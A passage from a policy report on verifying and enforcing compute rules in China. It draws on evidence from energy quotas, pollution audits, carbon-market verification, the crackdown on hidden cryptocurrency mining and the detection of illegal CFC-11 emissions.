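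The relatives were small, with an average output 19.3% of the listed company's. Their extra production was therefore worth

2.45 × 19.3% × 12.7% ≈ 6%

of the listed company's output. The listed company's own output had fallen by 14.5% in the comparable estimate, so its relatives made up about 41% of the loss. This is a share of lost production, not of lost energy savings. Energy use at the relatives rose by 30% to 32%, but that figure covers only the larger ones with energy data and may not hold for the rest.

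Companies with no connection to the listed ones took some of the remaining business, and their output rose by 7% to 8% on average. This also distorts the first comparison, because the programme increased output in the group meant to show what would have happened without it. To correct for both effects, Qiaoyi Chen and colleagues built a model of the industries that closely reproduced the observed changes in output. With the model, the estimated annual saving falls from about 100 million tonnes to 48 million.

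So about half the apparent saving disappeared. Part of that half was never a real saving, because it came from growth in the comparison group. The estimate of 48 million tonnes also depends on the model's assumptions, such as how readily customers switch suppliers. But official assessments, which had looked only at how the listed companies' energy use changed over time, had declared the programme effective and led Beijing to expand it to about 16,000 companies.

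*Herding Cats* (2021) applied statistical tests for manipulation to compliance reports from a large Chinese industrial energy-efficiency programme and found evidence that some companies had deliberately exaggerated their performance in the first phase. Better auditing could catch such exaggeration, but even perfect audits of the 1,008 companies on the programme's list would have missed furnaces owned by other companies.

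Qiaoyi Chen and colleagues also modelled a quota for each whole business group instead of for the listed company alone. For the same increase in prices, the group quota would save 10% more energy, or about 5 million tonnes a year. The gain is modest, presumably because unrelated competitors would still expand. But the rule would be fairly cheap to run, because regulators could find the related companies in public records, and there were fewer than a fifth as many of them as there were companies in the expanded programme.

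### Who should have to report

Owners could get around a compute rule in the same way if it applied to a list of facilities or companies. For example, if they had to report any company with at least 10 exaflops, a business group with 36 exaflops could divide them among four companies with 9 each and report nothing. Moving a computing job is also easier than moving steel production, provided the other company has suitable chips and the connections between sites are fast enough.

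The duty to report should therefore fall on the ultimate owner, whoever controls the companies that hold the chips, and that owner should declare all their chips together. Under the energy programme, a company's target followed it if it split up, and a compute rule could likewise make the reporting duty follow the chips. The rule would still need to define control by more than shareholdings, since a 25% cutoff would encourage stakes of 24%.

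Counting companies with the same owner together might prevent more of the leakage for compute than it did for energy. A tonne of coal does the same damage whoever burns it, so growth at unrelated steelmakers cancelled out some of the saving. With compute, the main danger is that one developer above the threshold looks like several below it. An unrelated company that stays below the threshold on its own hasn't helped anyone evade the rule.

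Such a developer may own no chips. If it rents them from four unrelated owners, even a perfect list of chip owners will show those four but not the large project. For training runs, regulators have to total compute by ultimate user, including both rented and owned chips, which again depends on know-your-customer checks.

Local state companies are harder to fit into either definition. A city's water company and its computing centre may be connected only because the same municipal office holds the shares of both. Qiaoyi Chen and colleagues left out companies connected only in this way, which makes sense for steel, since common state ownership doesn't mean that two mills coordinate their production. If a compute rule made the same exception, a city could spread its chips across several of its own companies. Without the exception, the city government would be the ultimate owner and would have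 to file the declaration that its own data bureau is supposed to check.

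## Trials and evaluations of remedies: inspectors, auditors and public complaints

A data bureau that checks its own city's chip declaration is in much the same position as an auditor paid by the company it audits. Governments have tried to reduce such conflicts of interest by changing who pays the auditor, sending more inspectors, letting the public complain, or moving local agencies under a higher office. The evidence is best for the remedies involving auditors, extra inspections and complaints, because researchers have assigned these at random, so the plants that got them initially differed from the others only by chance. For inspection teams from Beijing and reorganised agencies, researchers have had to compare places and dates that officials chose.

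### Auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. Under the original scheme, plants chose their own auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average. Some people in the business said a report could cost as little as 10,000. Honest sampling at a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000, which means many auditors can't have been taking all the samples. The regulator considered the reports useless and barely reviewed them.

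In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. About half of the 473 plants in their sample, all around Gujarat's two largest cities, came under new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained. Staff from engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

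The rechecks showed how bad the old system was. The table gives the share of dust readings from boiler chimneys that were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. A false reading in that range would meet the limit without attracting attention.

| Plants | Auditors' readings | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

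About six months after the last audit visits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% cut in emissions. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and limiting the influence of the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Almost all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the pollution limit hardly changed.

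The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold. Accurate reports changed plants' behaviour mainly where they were likely to lead to these sanctions.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The lottery and the central fund stopped plants from dismissing strict auditors, rewarding lenient ones with the next year's contract, or bargaining over the fee.

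But an independent auditor can still stay in the office and invent the numbers. Duflo and colleagues' cost figures imply that this would have saved about 26,000 rupees per audit. If there is a 20% chance that someone will recheck a false reading, honest work pays only if getting caught costs at least

26,000 / 0.2 = 130,000 rupees

or nearly three audit fees. The accuracy bonus was too small to do this by itself, since an auditor who fell from the top pay band to the bottom lost only 17,500 rupees per audit. Auditors presumably also feared losing future work.

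The experiment can't show how much each part contributed, because Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three together and then added the bonus for everyone under the new rules. Reported pollution at these plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just as the bonus began, but stayed flat at the other plants, which suggests that the bonus had some effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part would be weak alone. Without rechecks, auditors could take the higher pay without reporting more accurately. Even with rechecks, they would still have a reason to keep a reputation for leniency if there were no lottery.

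The trial also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people doing the rechecks might have started to collude with the auditors. Gujarat extended parts of the reform to the whole state in 2015, with software assigning auditors at random and plants paying a fixed price. J-PAL gives no figures on whether the statewide audits have stayed accurate.

### Twice as many inspections

The same researchers also tested simply inspecting plants more often. In Gujarat, recently retired staff of the regulator made extra visits, which roughly doubled inspections of each plant from two to four a year, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds evaluations. Inspectors cited these plants for more violations. But *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) found that the plants complied only slightly better.

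The extra visits went to plants at random, so many went to plants that weren't the worst polluters. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it visited half of them less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. In Duflo and colleagues' simulations, visits chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits, even though the regulator's information was poor.

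The two Gujarat experiments together suggest assigning inspectors by lottery but using judgement to choose which sites they inspect. A data bureau with a few inspectors should send them to the sites that look suspicious. But the bureau could also use that discretion to avoid the mayor's computing centre, so a higher office would have to choose which city-owned sites to inspect.

### Complaints about visible violations

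By 2020, China's public network of automatic pollution sensors covered 24,620 large industrial plants, which released more than three-quarters of the country's industrial emissions. The legal limits appear beside the readings, so the local environmental bureau and the public can see a violation. More than a third of the plants still broke a limit in 2019. Most had the equipment to comply but sometimes switched it off to save energy.

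In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (2024), Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues tested whether complaints would help. From May to December 2020, volunteers watched for violations at all these plants. They never complained about a randomly chosen seventh of the plants. For another five-sevenths, they complained privately by sending the bureau a direct message, filling in an official web form, or phoning the bureau or the company. For the last seventh, they posted the complaint on Weibo, a social network similar to Twitter, and tagged the bureau. Public and private complaints used essentially the same wording. Students first checked each apparent violation and rejected more than half as faulty readings or effects of plants shutting down. The volunteers filed 2,941 complaints.

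Plants in the control group broke a limit on 0.94% of days. Private complaints reduced this rate by 24% and public ones by 62%. Public complaints also lowered the average concentration of sulphur dioxide in the plants' emissions by 12%. The volunteers' choice of private channel made no clear difference.

The complaints seem to have worked because of the risk of public anger, since the bureaus could already look up the pollution information in them. Regulators told the researchers that local leaders often wanted them to go easy on important companies, but that a protest could end an official's career. When Buntaine and colleagues paid for about ten extra likes and shares on a post, the bureau became 40% more likely to reply and nearly 65% more likely to inspect the plant.

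To test whether bureaus had just moved their effort from other plants to the ones that attracted complaints, the researchers varied the share of plants open to complaints, with 95% in some cities and 70% in others. Plants that received no complaints did no worse in the 95% cities, and sulphur dioxide in those cities' air was 3.5% lower, although that estimate is imprecise.

The main weakness is that the violation figures come from the plants' own sensors. Karplus, Zhang and Almond's comparison with satellite data gave some reason to distrust such sensors where limits are strict. But Buntaine and colleagues found no sign that complaints led to tampering, and the city air measurements don't depend on those sensors. The effect appeared within a few weeks and lasted as long as the volunteers kept complaining. Whether plants stayed clean after December 2020 is unknown.

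Pressure from shareholders seems to have a much smaller effect. In another Chinese field experiment, Wong, Yu and colleagues posted requests on investor platforms, and later violations fell by 4.2% (*Do firms respond to calls for environmental improvements made by retail investors?*, 2024).

Compute lacks most of the conditions that made the pollution complaints work. The government had published each plant's readings beside the limit, so volunteers didn't need to live nearby, and the bureau had to worry about residents who breathed the air. Neighbours of a data centre may complain about its noise or water use, which could reveal an unlisted building. But they are unlikely to recognise an undeclared cluster or to protest about a training run. Employees, competitors and grid engineers might know more. Unlike the complaints in the experiment, their information would be new to Beijing, so its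 value wouldn't depend on how many people shared it.

### When inspectors from Beijing leave

Since 2016, Beijing has sent central environmental inspection teams to the provinces, usually for about a month at a time, to examine local governments as well as companies. The first round covered all 31 mainland provinces, and more than 17,000 officials faced consequences. In June 2025, teams criticised three cities in Inner Mongolia and Shandong for bringing in heavily polluting industries without capacity limits, as Hou and Yuan (2025) reported in *Inspectors rip cities over air pollution management*.

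Pollution fell quickly when the teams arrived. Karplus and Wu (2019), in *Crackdowns in Hierarchies*, matched the dates of the visits with frequent readings from coal power plants. Sulphur dioxide concentrations were 25% to 27% lower during the inspections but returned to their earlier level within about two months. Plants had relied on temporary measures and generated less electricity while the inspectors were there. Allowing citizens to complain during the visits didn't make the gains last longer.

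Beijing chose where and when to send its teams, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. Still, another cause is unlikely to explain why pollution fell and rose again around the visits. The effect on city air as a whole is less clear. Some evaluations of the first round found only a brief improvement, while others found that part of the improvement lasted, mainly in fine particles.

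In a later version of *Crackdowns in Hierarchies*, Karplus and Wu reported that pollution returned sooner at state-owned plants that answered to the central government than at those that answered to the city, although Beijing's own companies should have the most to fear from its inspectors. This is probably because a city bureau has little power over a company that outranks the city, so once the inspectors had left, no local official could make these plants limit their pollution.

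This weakens the case that central ownership makes compute easier to govern. Beijing can give China Mobile orders that a mayor can't block, but a city data bureau may be unable to get its inspectors into China Mobile's facilities. If a ministry wanted regular checks on the carriers' clusters, it would probably have to send its own inspectors.

A month-long visit might also work better for rules on holding chips than for rules on training runs. A power plant can turn on a filter for a month and then turn it off, but an owner who wants to hide thousands of chips has to move them or keep the inspectors out of the building. A training run is easier to hide because the developer can save its progress, stop before the inspectors arrive and resume after they leave. A 90-day run would then take about 120 days, which is expensive but probably wouldn't make the developer give up.

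### Moving the local agency up a level

In May 2010, the government of Guzhen county in Anhui province removed six environmental officials, including the head of the county's environmental bureau. They had inspected a rubber factory three times in 20 days, which the county considered bad for investment. The county could remove them because it controlled the bureau's budget and senior appointments.

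A reform that began in 2016 took this power away from counties. County environmental bureaus became branches of the city bureau, which took over their tasks, funding and staff. In *Organizing regulatory structure and local air quality*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the date each county bureau put up its new sign to compare counties that had made the change with those that hadn't. In counties that had, the air quality index, which is higher when air is dirtier, was 8.6% lower after 14 weeks and 25.1% lower after 24.

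That is a surprisingly large effect for a change of employer, about as large as the fall at power plants during Beijing's inspections, and it came during years when the government was trying many other ways to clean the air. Li and colleagues found that the two groups of counties had followed similar trends before the reform, which makes it more believable that the reform helped, even if the true effect was smaller than a quarter. They also found that county bureaus became more likely to impose penalties and that county governments bought more environmental equipment and services.

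Air quality improved more where the city government was closer to the county and where internet coverage was better, perhaps because the city could supervise its new branch more easily. A national office for compute would be much farther from the counties.

The reform was milder at the city level. Provincial bureaus gained the right to nominate the heads of city bureaus, but city governments still ran the bureaus and had a say in the appointments. Chen, Shi, Zhang and Zhang studied this part of the reform in 2024 and, according to Li and colleagues, focused on how it changed bureau heads' promotion incentives, while the county study examined collusion between officials and companies.

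Moving inspectors up one level of government may not be enough to enforce rules on compute. Putting a county data office under the city would help if the county were protecting a private data centre. It would not help if the city government were hiding chips at Wuhan's computing centre, because the office would report to that same government. City-owned centres need an inspector who answers to the province or to Beijing.

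Such changes are also reversible. China put drug regulators under provincial control after 1998 and had returned them to local governments by 2008.

### Verifiers in the carbon market

China's carbon markets are the nearest Chinese equivalent to the audits in Gujarat. A company in such a market needs an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits, so it saves money by reporting less. The company calculates its own emissions, and a verifier then checks the calculation. If S is the company's figure and V the verifier's, the discrepancy is

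D = (S − V) / V

In Beijing's trial market, the average size of the discrepancy fell from 17% for 2012 emissions to 4% for 2014 and 2015. These figures cover 403 organisations, including some universities and hospitals. In Hubei province, the average was 6% for 2014 and 5% for 2015, too small a change to mean much.

Most of the early errors in Beijing's reports appear to have been honest mistakes. About three-quarters came from carelessness or misunderstood rules in both years, while the number of errors per report fell from 3.7 to 1.9. Even figures for gas and electricity, which companies can read off a meter, were often wrong at first. The first chip declarations under a compute rule would probably contain many such mistakes, so an early mismatch between a declaration and an invoice would be weak evidence of cheating.

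Beijing's city government appointed and paid the verifiers of companies' emissions for three years, then made companies pay for the check on their 2015 emissions. Some verifiers were stricter than others. Switching from the most widely used verifier to a particularly strict one would have moved the result about six percentage points against the company. But companies with unfavourable results were no more likely than others to change verifiers, and those that changed didn't choose more lenient ones.

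This is reassuring but limited, because companies had paid for only one year of checks and D measures only how closely the verifier's figure matches the company's. If a verifier copies the company's false figure, D is zero, just as it is when both are honest. The Beijing figures include no third measurement like the one in Gujarat, where engineering colleges took their own measurements and could detect that kind of collusion.

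The national carbon market opened for power companies in 2021. The environment ministry sent 31 teams to check emissions reports between October and December that year, according to China Daily. In March 2022, it named four firms that had worked on the reports. Caixin's *Government Slams Carbon Emissions Trackers Over Data Fraud* (2022) reported that the ministry accused them of manipulating reports and falsifying test dates and emissions data. One of them, the Beijing consultancy Zhongtan Nengtou, had forged coal tests and advised power companies to submit fake coal samples, according to S&P Global. Some plants hadn't kept their samples from 2019 and 2020.

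In the national carbon market, provincial environment departments arrange the official verification, so plants don't choose their final verifier. But this offers little protection when consultants and laboratories working for the plants can falsify evidence, such as coal samples, before the verifier sees it. Europe's carbon market also had major fraud cases in its early years, as Dialogue Earth points out, and later developed effective controls.

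Fines were small at first. The 2021 rules set a maximum of 30,000 yuan for a false report, according to Sustainable Investor, although a company could also lose allowances. With allowances at around 50 yuan each, the maximum fine equalled the price of emitting 600 tonnes, which a large coal plant does in about an hour. A national regulation that took effect in May 2024 raised the fine for falsified data to between 500,000 and 2 million yuan, or more if the company had gained a lot from the falsification. It also bars a firm from both preparing and reviewing emissions reports in the same province. These changes address the weaknesses that the scandal exposed, but nobody appears to have tested their effect by independently remeasuring emissions.

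### Who should audit a data centre?

The Gujarat results suggest that who appoints, pays and rechecks the inspector matters more than the number of visits. For compute, Beijing could assign each large data centre an auditor drawn by lot from a national pool. Owners would pay a fixed fee into a central fund, and a second team would recount the chips at some sites. Auditors would have to give up other business with the owners and local governments. This would rule out conflicts of interest like those of the companies running China's air monitors, which sold equipment to the cities they were measuring, and of Zhongtan Nengtou, which advised the companies whose data it forged.

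Many people can count servers and compare serial numbers with invoices, but it might be difficult to find enough auditors who can tell from a cluster's records whether it has been training a large model. People with that skill probably work mostly for AI developers, cloud companies and chip makers, which compete with the sites or supply them.

Rechecks also work only for things that don't change much between visits. A chip count or a customer file should still be right ten days later, although a second auditor may also miss a forged file. A training run may have finished by then, so the second auditor would have only the operator's logs, much as the carbon verifiers had only the coal samples that plants gave them.

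For a foreign government, the conflict of interest also exists at the national level, because auditors whom Beijing appoints and pays depend on Beijing. Choosing auditors from a pool that both governments had approved would reduce the problem, as would rechecks by people the foreign government had chosen. Either would require China to let outsiders influence who enters its data centres.

Auditors also need a site to visit. In each year of the Gujarat experiment, about three in ten plants filed no audit, and the new rules made no significant difference to that share. Some of these plants weren't subject to the requirement, but others risked a penalty. Better auditors make declarations more truthful, but they have nothing to check if the owner of a secret cluster never declares it.

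## Case reports: cryptocurrency mining and a banned refrigerant

Chinese businesses have continued at least two banned activities on a large scale without declaring them: mining cryptocurrency and making CFC-11, an ozone-destroying chemical used in refrigerators and insulating foam. A cryptocurrency mine is the closest physical match to a hidden AI cluster, because both are buildings full of chips that use a lot of electricity. Although unrelated to computing, the CFC-11 case is a rare example of foreigners catching a treaty breach inside China that Beijing had either missed or not reported.

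Miners run chips day and night to solve numerical puzzles. The network behind a currency such as Bitcoin pays new coins to whoever solves each puzzle first, so a miner's income depends mainly on how many guesses, called hashes, the machines can make per second.

### A showcase in Fuzhou

Xiao Yi became Party secretary of Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province, in 2015. In 2017 he led a delegation to Germany and agreed a $1.69 billion deal for a "supercomputer" centre, according to TechNode. The partners were a German company, Genesis Mining, and a local one, Chuangshiji, controlled by the businessman Lin Qingxing. The Block's *The story behind a massive bitcoin mining heist in China* (2021) reports that the city promised land, resources and political support. The city announced that the centre would have room for half a million "super servers" but didn't say that they would mine cryptocurrency.

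Xiao knew what they were for. In a television programme made by the Party's discipline commission and the state broadcaster, Lin recalled telling him. Lin also told Xiao that the city's digital economy needed a success like this and that it would count as a political achievement (Yang, 2023, *Official confesses to 'blindly promote virtual currency mining' in anti-graft documentary*).

In 2018 the central government told local governments to help mining companies leave the business, and banned new projects under any guise. Xiao kept Chuangshiji running. According to the programme, the company ran about 160,000 machines and used around 10% of Fuzhou's electricity from 2017 to 2020. Xiao had city departments make up statistics and move the company's power use into a different category. He also pushed government agencies to provide more than 2.4 billion yuan in loans, guarantees and other support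 for a new data centre. According to *Expelled Communist Party official named and shamed in televised confession* (Shen, 2023), Xiao told the company to "put up a performance" when officials visited or inspected it.

Genesis Mining later sued to recover its equipment, which it listed as 560,000 graphics processors and 60,580 Antminer S9s, which can only mine cryptocurrency. That list roughly fits the official count of 160,000 machines if the other 100,000 each held five or six graphics processors, a plausible number for a mining rig. The S9s alone would have drawn about 80 megawatts, nearly twice as much as the example cluster of 32,000 AI chips. Graphics processors are in the same family as the chips that train AI models, but mining rigs lack the fast connections between chips that a large training run needs.

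The city falsified what the building was for, but nobody tried to hide the building itself. An employee told a Chinese newspaper that on some days seven or eight groups came to learn from its success. A planner in Beijing who compared Fuzhou's total electricity use with the size of its data centres might have found nothing wrong, because the power use and the data centres were both real. A register of computing facilities could have listed the site's address, owner and approximate number of machines correctly while misstating what the machines were used for, which was the only thing that made the site illegal.

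The official evidence for the invented statistics and staged inspections comes from the television programme, not from the court's verdict or the discipline commission's statement. In August 2023 a court in Hangzhou sentenced Xiao to life in prison for taking bribes worth more than 125 million yuan, and to six years for abuse of power. *Former adviser jailed for bribery* (Cao, 2023) reports the court's finding that from 2017 to 2021 he had given subsidies, funding and guaranteed electricity to businesses linked to virtual currency. The commission's statement of November 2021 said he had "abused his power to introduce and support companies" that mined (translated in Wang, *China accuses digital economy promoter of crypto-linked corruption*). The commission, which had investigated Xiao, helped to make the programme, and it was broadcast while he was waiting for his verdict, so he had good reason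 to agree with everything in it. Still, the commission had no obvious reason to make up a story in which a whole city government deceives its superiors.

### The partner who sued

In September 2018 Chuangshiji stopped paying Genesis Mining, accused Genesis of not paying its electricity bills on time, and sent the mining income to Chuangshiji's own accounts. Genesis sued in a Fuzhou court the next year. People familiar with the case told The Block that the local government's protection of Lin delayed the lawsuit, and that Genesis then took the rare step of going through the German embassy. The case reached China's Supreme Court, which ordered the return of nearly half a million graphics processors. TechNode dates the ruling to June 2021, a month after investigators opened their case against Xiao.

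People in the industry believe that the lawsuit drew attention to Lin's mine, though no official account links it to the investigation. This seems likely, but the evidence is limited to unnamed sources and the order of events. If they are right, a mine using a tenth of a city's power ran for about three years and was exposed only because its owner cheated a partner that had an embassy's support. The case might have ended differently if Lin had kept paying or, as The Block's reporter thought, if the partner had been Chinese.

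The case fits the collusion theory well, because the city supervised the company and also depended on it for prestige and investment. It also suggests that those who inform on a protected facility will resemble Genesis, which knew exactly what was in the building, had lost a large sum, and was outside the city's control. An AI developer that lost access to rented chips in a dispute with a city-owned computing centre might be in a similar position, but most customers would have more to lose by reporting to the central government.

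### Finding miners after the ban

Beijing turned against the whole cryptocurrency mining industry in May 2021. According to Fortune (2021), a person who had attended high-level meetings said officials had concluded that the industry's power use was a key reason for rising coal demand in some areas. Some coal producers had reopened idle pits without approval, and deadly accidents had increased. So the leadership was alerted partly by cryptocurrency mining's indirect effects on the coal industry.

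In September the NDRC and ten other bodies published a nationwide order against mining. It made provinces responsible for the result and left the work to cities and counties, which had to search the big-data parks and high-tech zones that many of them had set up themselves. They also had to investigate unusual power use, call in loans and end tax breaks.

This search is easier because few miners work alone. A single operator might wait years to solve a puzzle, so most connect their machines to a mining pool, an online service that combines many miners' efforts and shares out the income. The machines have to stay in contact with the pool, so a regulator who knows the pools' addresses can look for traffic to them, trace it to a network address in China, and ask the electricity company whose account serves that site.

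Officials in Jiangsu province found 4,502 network addresses in this way, which together used about 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day, according to Forkast's *China's Jiangsu province works to wipe out covert crypto mining*. That is an average of 10.8 megawatts, or 2.4 kilowatts per address, about as much as an electric kettle. The method can therefore detect very small operations when their traffic is visible. All the mining they had found in Jiangsu, one of China's richest provinces, used roughly as much power as a single site with 8,000 AI chips.

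Fortune's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China's state firms* (2021) reported that about a fifth of the addresses belonged to public institutions. Neighbouring Zhejiang looked specifically for miners using public resources, such as those of state companies, government agencies and universities, and identified 184 suspect addresses. Neither province named the institutions. Some of the miners may have been employees who plugged in machines without telling anyone, so they didn't necessarily have official protection. But a search that relied on public bodies to report their own miners would probably have missed many of them.

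The provincial communications administration, which answers mainly to Beijing, carried out the search in Jiangsu. It had the network data, no investments of its own to protect, and the backing of a political campaign. The case lends some support to giving such offices a role in enforcing compute rules, but the miners it found were tiny and Jiangsu had little reason to defend them. Nobody seems to have tested the same office against a flagship project that a city's Party secretary supported.

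Mining was easier to hide in power records. Forkast reported that miners in Guangzhou disguised 190 machines as electric vehicle charging stations, which also use a lot of electricity, and ran them for more than 1,000 hours before officials noticed. That is about six weeks, or nearly half of a 90-day training run. In November 2021, two months after the nationwide order, the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 was still detecting an average of 109,000 active mining addresses a day. That month, the NDRC announced another campaign against large mines and those backed by state-owned companies, with punitive electricity prices for offenders.

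### How much mining survived

Before the ban, China had by far the largest share of the world's Bitcoin mining, 46% in April 2021 by one estimate. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) put the reported share at practically zero in July and August 2021 and at 22% in September. Hashrate Index, a data service owned by a company that sells hardware and software to miners, publishes newer estimates every quarter. Its *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* is the source of the figures below for late 2025 (Hashrate Index, 2025) and mid-2026 (Philpot, 2026).

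The table gives speeds in exahashes (10^18 guesses) per second. They can't be converted into exaflops, because a hash is a different kind of calculation.

| Period | Estimate from | China's share | Exahashes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August 2021 | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | about 0% | about 0 |
| September 2021 | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | 22.3% | 30 |
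| January 2022 | Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | 21.1% | 40 |
| Late 2025 | Hashrate Index | 14.1% | 145 |
| Mid-2026 | Philpot | 12.2% | 115 |

The zero is almost certainly wrong, because nobody can build or find hidden sites for a fifth of the world's mining in a month. The Cambridge researchers got miners' locations from four mining pools, which infer them from network addresses. A miner can fake an address by sending traffic through a server abroad. The researchers think many Chinese miners did this in the first weeks after the ban, then grew confident enough to stop or switched to servers inside China. The data also put 3% of world mining in Germany and 2% in Ireland, though the researchers knew of no significant mining in either country.

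The shutdown was nevertheless real. The speed of the whole Bitcoin network can be estimated from how quickly miners solve its puzzles, wherever their machines are, so they can't fake it by using a foreign server. It fell from more than 190 exahashes per second before the ban to 57 on 27 June 2021. Single-day figures are noisy, but a fall that large means a great many machines stopped running. Beijing was able to shut down most of a large industry within weeks, but it was much less successful at keeping it shut down.

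The estimates for 2025 and 2026 are less precise than their decimal places imply. Hashrate Index combines pool data with data on mining-machine sales and the use of certain software, according to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026). Another data company, CryptoQuant, put China's share at 15% to 20% at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report reprinted by GulfBase (2025). The same report contains better evidence that mining in China had revived. Canaan, a large maker of mining machines, earned 30.3% of its revenue in China in 2024, up from 2.8% in 2022. Making and selling the machines is still legal in China, so the company had no need to hide those sales.

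If the latest figure is about right and the machines use around 25 joules per trillion hashes, banned mining in China was drawing nearly 3 gigawatts in mid-2026. That would power more than 60 clusters of 32,000 AI chips each. China's share of global mining has halved since 2021, but its miners' combined hash rate is almost four times what it was in September 2021, because the network has grown and the machines have improved.

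A source at a maker of mining machines told Reuters that cash-strapped local governments had built too many data centres, creating a glut of electricity and computing power that contributed to the revival of cryptocurrency mining. This is one unnamed person's explanation, but it is what one would expect from computing centres that can't cover the depreciation of their chips. A miner in Xinjiang gave the simpler explanation that the region produces more electricity than it can send elsewhere.

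Beijing may also have stopped trying very hard to enforce the ban. Some people in the industry see signs that its attitude towards digital currencies is softening, and O'Brien's argument that the centre expects only some of its orders to take effect would apply in that case. But Philpot attributes part of the latest decline to continuing enforcement in Xinjiang. China's estimated speed fell by about 21% between late 2025 and mid-2026, while the world total fell by about 8%. That fits Philpot's explanation, though a halving of the Bitcoin price had also made older machines unprofitable everywhere. The survival of mining shows that a ban can leave gigawatts of forbidden computing in place, but it doesn't show whether the centre couldn't find the machines or didn't much mind them.

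### A gas that blew across the sea

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, required every country to stop producing CFC-11 by 2010. Governments report their own production to the treaty's secretariat, and the world total they reported had been close to zero since 2006.

Scientists can check the total against the air. Sunlight high in the atmosphere destroys about 2% of all CFC-11 each year, and nature makes none to replace it. If L is the amount destroyed in a year and D the amount by which the total in the atmosphere falls, emissions must be

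E = L − D

Some emissions were expected, because old foam and refrigerators leak for decades, but they should have been shrinking. Stephen Montzka, a chemist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) that the amount of the gas in the atmosphere had declined steadily from 2002 to 2012 and then only about half as fast. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%.

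A change in air circulation could also have slowed the decline, and the paper's more detailed simulations suggested it might account for up to half of the apparent increase. The rest had to come from a new source. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, so the source was in the north. An observatory in Hawaii had begun to record high levels of CFC-11 together with other industrial pollutants in air from eastern Asia.

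Rigby and colleagues narrowed this down in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019). They used frequent measurements from Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and Hateruma, a small Japanese island near Taiwan. Each reading y is the sum of a background level b and whatever the wind has picked up on its way:

y = b + Σ hᵢeᵢ

Here eᵢ is the unknown emission from area i, and hᵢ is how strongly that area affects the station on that day, which a weather model can calculate. One reading gives only one equation for many unknowns, so the researchers use thousands of readings taken under different winds to estimate the emissions that best fit them all.

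At least 40% to 60% of the global increase in emissions came from eastern China, mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, give or take about 3,000 tonnes. The researchers couldn't locate the rest, because few stations take such frequent readings and most of the world's industrial regions, including western China, are out of their range.

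A wind model can trace emissions to a province but not to a factory, so the evidence on individual factories comes from people who contacted them. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted 21 Chinese companies in the foam business for its report *Blowing It*, and 18 of them, in ten provinces, confirmed that they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal substitutes. One supplier said that local officers phoned before a city inspection so that the factory could close for the day, much as Zhou's township officials had done with the family-planning team. But suppliers may boast to someone they take for a customer. The owner of a refrigerator factory in Shandong told The New York Times that nobody had ever come to check what it used, which sounds more like neglect than protection. The evidence that officials helped is much weaker for CFC-11 than in Fuzhou.

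### What Beijing said, and then did

Chinese officials promised to investigate. They accepted that there was some illegal production, but their early findings suggested that it was small. By November 2018 they had inspected more than 1,100 foam businesses, reported illegal CFC-11 at only a few, and seized a few dozen tonnes, while the measurements pointed to thousands of tonnes a year. Either the inspectors had missed most of it, or the factories had stopped using it before the inspectors arrived, which is quite possible because the news had covered the problem all summer.

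A later case makes it harder to believe that the trade was ever small. In March 2020 a court in Deqing, a county in Zhejiang, convicted a foam-materials company that had bought 849.5 tonnes of CFC-11 between August 2017 and June 2019. The company kept buying for about a year after Montzka's paper and throughout the national inspection. The court fined it 700,000 yuan and sentenced its representative to ten months in prison.

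Beijing also targeted carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. A small number of large chemical plants produce it as a by-product, and the environment ministry posted inspectors at those plants. Watching a few suppliers is easier than searching thousands of foam workshops, and proposals for compute rules start with chips for much the same reason.

Eastern China's CFC-11 emissions fell quickly, to an estimated 5,000 tonnes or so in 2019, according to *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park et al., 2021), which used data from the same two island stations. This was 10,000 tonnes less than the yearly average for 2014 to 2017, and no more than before the illegal production began. Global emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019.

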